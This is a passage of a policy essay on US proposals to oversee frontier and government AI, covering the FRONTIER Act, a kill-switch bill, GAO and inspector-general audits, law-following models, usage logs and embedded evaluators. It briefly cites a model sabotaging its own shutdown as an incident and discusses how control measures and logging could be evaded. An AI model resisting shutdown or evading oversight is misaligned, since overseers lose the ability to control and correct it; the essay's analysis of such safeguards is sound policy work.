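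The bill would also give a president a new power to abuse. A president who controlled a secret project could have the commerce secretary issue a provisional order suspending a rival company's model for several weeks on weak evidence. Judges could not review that order until a final one was issued, except to hear claims that the law itself was unconstitutional.

The FRONTIER Act would reveal little about a project run by the government. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", and its requirements apply to developers operating in commerce. A company could delay publishing its report on a model deployed confidentially for national security if it sent the report to a new under secretary of commerce. A more useful provision would let state attorneys general, whom the president cannot dismiss, opt to receive companies' incident reports. But the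 bill would also block some state rules on frontier AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office lists California's SB 53 among them.

Representative Ted Lieu's proposed *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) addresses the risk of companies losing control of their models. It would cover commercial providers that earn at least $500 million a year from systems costing more than $100 million in computing power to develop. These providers would have to be able to shut a system down. After an incident, such as a model sabotaging its own shutdown, the homeland security secretary could order a shutdown and would have to report to Congress. The company could appeal to the D.C. Circuit. These measures would not help if the model were working exactly as the president's aides intended.

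Other bills also focus on developers. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), aims to improve tracking of AI safety and security incidents. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report such incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

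None of these bills appears to have become law by early December. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). A September 17 report said the House had not yet voted on any of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that Congress has not passed will expire when the new Congress begins in January, and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

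### Investigators whom the president can dismiss

Congress could create an inspector general for AI with authority to follow a model from one agency to another and into the White House, which has no inspector general now. The law could let the president remove this official only for misconduct or neglect of duty, but after *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president might dismiss the official anyway and ask the courts to strike down the limit. White House staff could also withhold records by claiming executive privilege. The FRONTIER Act's under secretary would be no substitute, because the commerce secretary would choose that official and the job would be to supervise companies.

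GAO would be a legally safer choice because only Congress can remove its head, so the president could not end an audit by firing the auditor. Forethought wants Congress to expand GAO's capacity to audit AI in national security. Congress would also have to settle GAO's long dispute with the intelligence agencies by giving GAO a clear right to their records. Even then, a tough audit would not be guaranteed, because the president nominates GAO's head.

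### Models that obey whoever controls them

In the case of the governor's email, a model that refused the aide's order would have prevented the break-in. Forethought supports research on law-following AI, meaning systems trained to obey the law and not just their instructions. It lists open questions, including which laws a model should follow and how it should decide whether an action would probably break them.

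A model should clearly refuse an order to hack a politician's email without a warrant, but the case is harder if government lawyers have approved the order in a secret opinion. If the model had to accept opinions from the Office of Legal Counsel, the president's own lawyers could declare the order lawful. If it relied on its own reading of the law, whoever trained it would gain some power over government decisions, which is much of what the Defense Department objected to in its dispute with Anthropic. A narrower rule, that government AI must not help undermine the constitutional order, would cause fewer mistaken refusals but might not stop an aide from reading one governor's email.

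Officials could train either rule out of their own copy of the model, so Forethought also wants detailed, widely supported rules for how government models should behave, and tests for qualities such as lawfulness. If Congress required agencies to publish the rules, inspectors could check that the copy in use still followed them after each retraining. Publishing every detail might help an enemy predict when a military model would refuse, so some rules about weapons would probably have to stay secret. For autonomous weapons, Forethought suggests requiring several people to authorise their use and limiting how much force one person can command. These limits would make a coup harder, but they might slow a response to an attack.

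Records of use may be the most practical safeguard, because they do not depend on the model's judgement. Forethought proposes comprehensive logs of government AI use, with the legal status of federal records. Software would flag suspicious entries and send them to a congressional committee or a body like the court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance. An outsider might then have learned of the aide's order in month 14, without an engineer having to risk her career. Managers could try to run the model without logging, so overseers would need their own copy of the logs and a way to check them against the computing power the project used.

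NSPM-11 also directs agencies to bring in several competing suppliers. Nguyen describes this as a hedge against any one company becoming a choke point. Rival models would help auditors guard against executive capture, but officials could also replace a company that objected to an illegal use with one that did not.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

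The evaluators would probably lose these rights over any part of the work that became classified, because their agreements bind the companies, not the government. Officials would decide whether an evaluator could see the classified work, and courts would be unlikely to overrule them. An evaluator who was given access could not publish her findings without permission.

She would keep her rights over the company's unclassified work, and could often report that part of the company was closed to her. The FRONTIER Act would strengthen this by making the largest developers hire licensed evaluators, who would have to describe any material limit on their access. However, the public version could be vague, because the bill allows redactions for national security. The bill also does not provide clearances for evaluators. Congress could require agencies to clear a few evaluators and let them tell the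 intelligence committees what they cannot publish.

### The risk of theft

Every extra overseer gives foreign spies another person to bribe or hack, so giving overseers copies of a model's weights would be a serious security risk. Overseers rarely need copies, because they can test the model on the project's own computers. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach to company audits. It lets a developer require auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to take notes or remove materials.

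Logs are harder to share safely because they could reveal intelligence targets and sources. A committee could see who gave an instruction and why, with sources' names removed, and ask for more detail if something looked wrong. Forethought accepts that some of its proposed rules might slow the government's adoption of AI. It prefers rules that reduce capability only slightly, since a democracy also has to survive foreign competition.

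### Can Congress bind the president?

A president could argue that some of these laws would be unconstitutional. The argument is weak against conditions on money Congress appropriates, or limits on powers it granted, such as export controls. It is stronger against a law that forces a president to admit particular outsiders to a military operation, or that sends an investigator into the White House. Against a classification statute, its strength is somewhere in between, though *Egan* leaves room for such a statute.

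The veto is a more immediate obstacle. Hickenlooper's letter estimates that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, but overriding a veto takes 67 Senate votes if every senator votes. Forethought points out that Congress must pass defence and intelligence bills every year, and that adding a provision to one is easier than passing a separate law. To block an oversight provision in the defence bill, the president would have to veto the whole bill. He could instead sign it and declare that the provision cannot limit his constitutional authority, as George H. W. Bush did with the Kennedy records law.
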